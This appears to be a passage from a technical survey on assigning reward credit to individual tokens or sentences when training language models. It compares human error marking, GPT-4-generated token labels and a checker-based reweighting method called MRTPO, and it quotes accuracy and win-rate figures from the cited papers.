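Zhang proves that such an omission can hide even whether an action helps or harms. To illustrate the proof, suppose a server is up half the time, but the log doesn't show when. An agent retries a request whenever the server is up, waits whenever it is down, and always succeeds. The log is consistent with two cases. In the first, retrying always works, but waiting fails when the server is up. In the second, waiting always works, but retrying fails when the server is down. Compared with waiting, retrying raises the average success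 rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 in the second, yet the logs are identical. To tell the cases apart, we would have to restore the server's state as well as the text and try both actions.

### Asking people to mark the errors

The most direct approach is to ask people where the errors are. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) did this for QA-Feedback, the dataset on which FRACTAL did badly. Workers marked irrelevant and false passages but recorded missing information for the answer as a whole, so they didn't have to blame a token for an omission.

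Marking one answer took workers about six minutes. The same workers could compare four answers to a question, in all six possible pairs, in about the same time, so marking took roughly four times as long per answer. Writing a good answer took about 15 minutes.

Two workers marked the errors in each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on those larger units. Labels for single tokens would presumably be much less consistent.

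The reward model for factual errors classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the one for relevance classified 69.6% of sentence parts correctly. In 30.5% of cases, people rated the answers of the language model trained with these reward models better than those of a model trained on preferences, and in 24.5% they rated them worse. With 200 test questions, that is 61 wins to 49, which could easily be chance. The advantage in completeness was clearer, with 19.5% of answers rated better and 9.5% rated worse.

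These labels still don't show which error decided a preference. To find that out, developers would have to ask judges to mark the passage that decided each comparison.

Makhija and colleagues labelled only a random 20% of the training sentences and used whole-text labels for the rest. The table shows the resulting models' AUC for ranking sentences or steps.

| Dataset | FRACTAL, whole-text labels only | 20% of sentence labels only | Both | All sentence labels |
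|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSpanQA | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.734 |
| QA-Feedback | 0.537 | 0.576 | 0.585 | 0.652 |
| WikiCatSum | 0.643 | 0.773 | 0.662 | 0.831 |
| PRM800K | 0.593 | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.652 |

Adding sentence labels to whole-text labels helped on every dataset, but the gains on MultiSpanQA and PRM800K were smaller than the variation between runs. On QA-Feedback, the only dataset with preference labels, recovery above chance rose from 24% to 56%. Most of this gain came from the sentence labels, which reached 50% without any preferences. There were about 19,000 of these labels, covering 20% of the training sentences, compared with 14,000 whole-text examples in the dataset.

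On WikiCatSum, training on the mixture worked much worse than training on the sentence labels alone. The model trained only on the bag loss had ranked sentences worse than chance on this dataset, so adding that loss probably counteracted what the model learned from the sentence labels.

### Asking a language model to mark them

*TLCR* (2024) gives GPT-4 both responses and the preference label, and asks it to consider why one response won and then revise the losing one with as few changes as possible. A program then finds the smallest set of additions, deletions and replacements that turns the original into the revision. Tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced count as negative, tokens that it added or substituted count as positive, and the rest are neutral.

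A smaller model learns to predict these labels from the token and its prefix. If it gives a token probability D of being positive, the token's reward is 2D − 1, so a probability of 0.1 gives a reward of −0.8.

Language models trained with these rewards scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, compared with 4.68 for ordinary whole-response rewards. Using GPT-4's revisions only as winning responses in ordinary preference pairs gave 4.21. The token labels themselves therefore seem to have helped, whereas in the experiment by Xu and colleagues nearly all of the gain came from the edited data.

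The smaller model predicted GPT-4's token labels with 81.4% accuracy. The paper treats this as evidence that the model reflects human preferences, but the accuracy shows only that the model learned to imitate GPT-4, because no person had labelled the tokens.

The two judges of the shirt response give the same preference labels for different reasons. GPT-4 receives the same information in both cases and would probably correct both "12" and "28". For the judge who reads only the price, the blame on "12" is wrong. If GPT-4 overlooks an invented citation, the citation counts as neutral, even if every judge rejected the response because of it. The blame comes from GPT-4's reading of the text, so it is not recovered from the preferences.

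Scoring sentences directly has the same limitation. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4 rate each sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and combined the ratings using chosen weights. These weights determine whether a correct but confusing sentence scores above a clear but incomplete one. The gains over ordinary DPO were modest. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, one model's win rate rose from 29.4% to 30.3%, with an uncertainty of about two points.

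### Using what a checker looks for

Automatic checkers can provide more reliable information because developers know exactly what each checker tests. MRTPO, the targeted-credit method in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, uses this information to distribute each reward among tokens. For a database query, the information might be the required format, an error message or the correct query.

The language model processes its finished response twice, once with the information from all the checkers and once with one checker's information removed. At every token t, MRTPO measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between the two runs. This distance qₜ is 0 if they are the same and at most 1. The token's weight is

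wₜ = (1 − β) + β qₜ / q̄

where q̄ is the average distance over the response and β is 0.5. A token with four times the average distance gets a weight of 2.5, and one with no distance gets 0.5. MRTPO multiplies the response's advantage for that reward by these weights. The average q̄ includes later tokens, so this is reweighting and lacks the guarantee of potential shaping.

Some checkers read a known part of the response, such as the end when a certain closing phrase is required, which made it possible to test whether the distances fall in the right place. When one model's responses satisfied such requirements, the relevant parts contained 10.1% of the tokens and 27.6% of the distance, but received only about 19% of the credit because half of the weight is uniform. When requirements were violated, the distance tended to move to where the missing text should have been, such as the first token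 when opening quotation marks were missing.

The paper also includes the shuffling test that Zhu and colleagues' experiment lacked. On database queries, average accuracy was 71.6% with equal weights and 73.2% with MRTPO. When the weights were shuffled among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, which is good evidence that it matters which tokens get which weights. The method made training steps only 10% to 20% longer.

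But MRTPO needs the checker's information to be in writing and to change the model's predictions. A preference label includes no such text. If judges also wrote down their reasons, such as "the price is wrong", developers could try the same technique with those reasons, but the reasons, rather than the label, would then identify the tokens.
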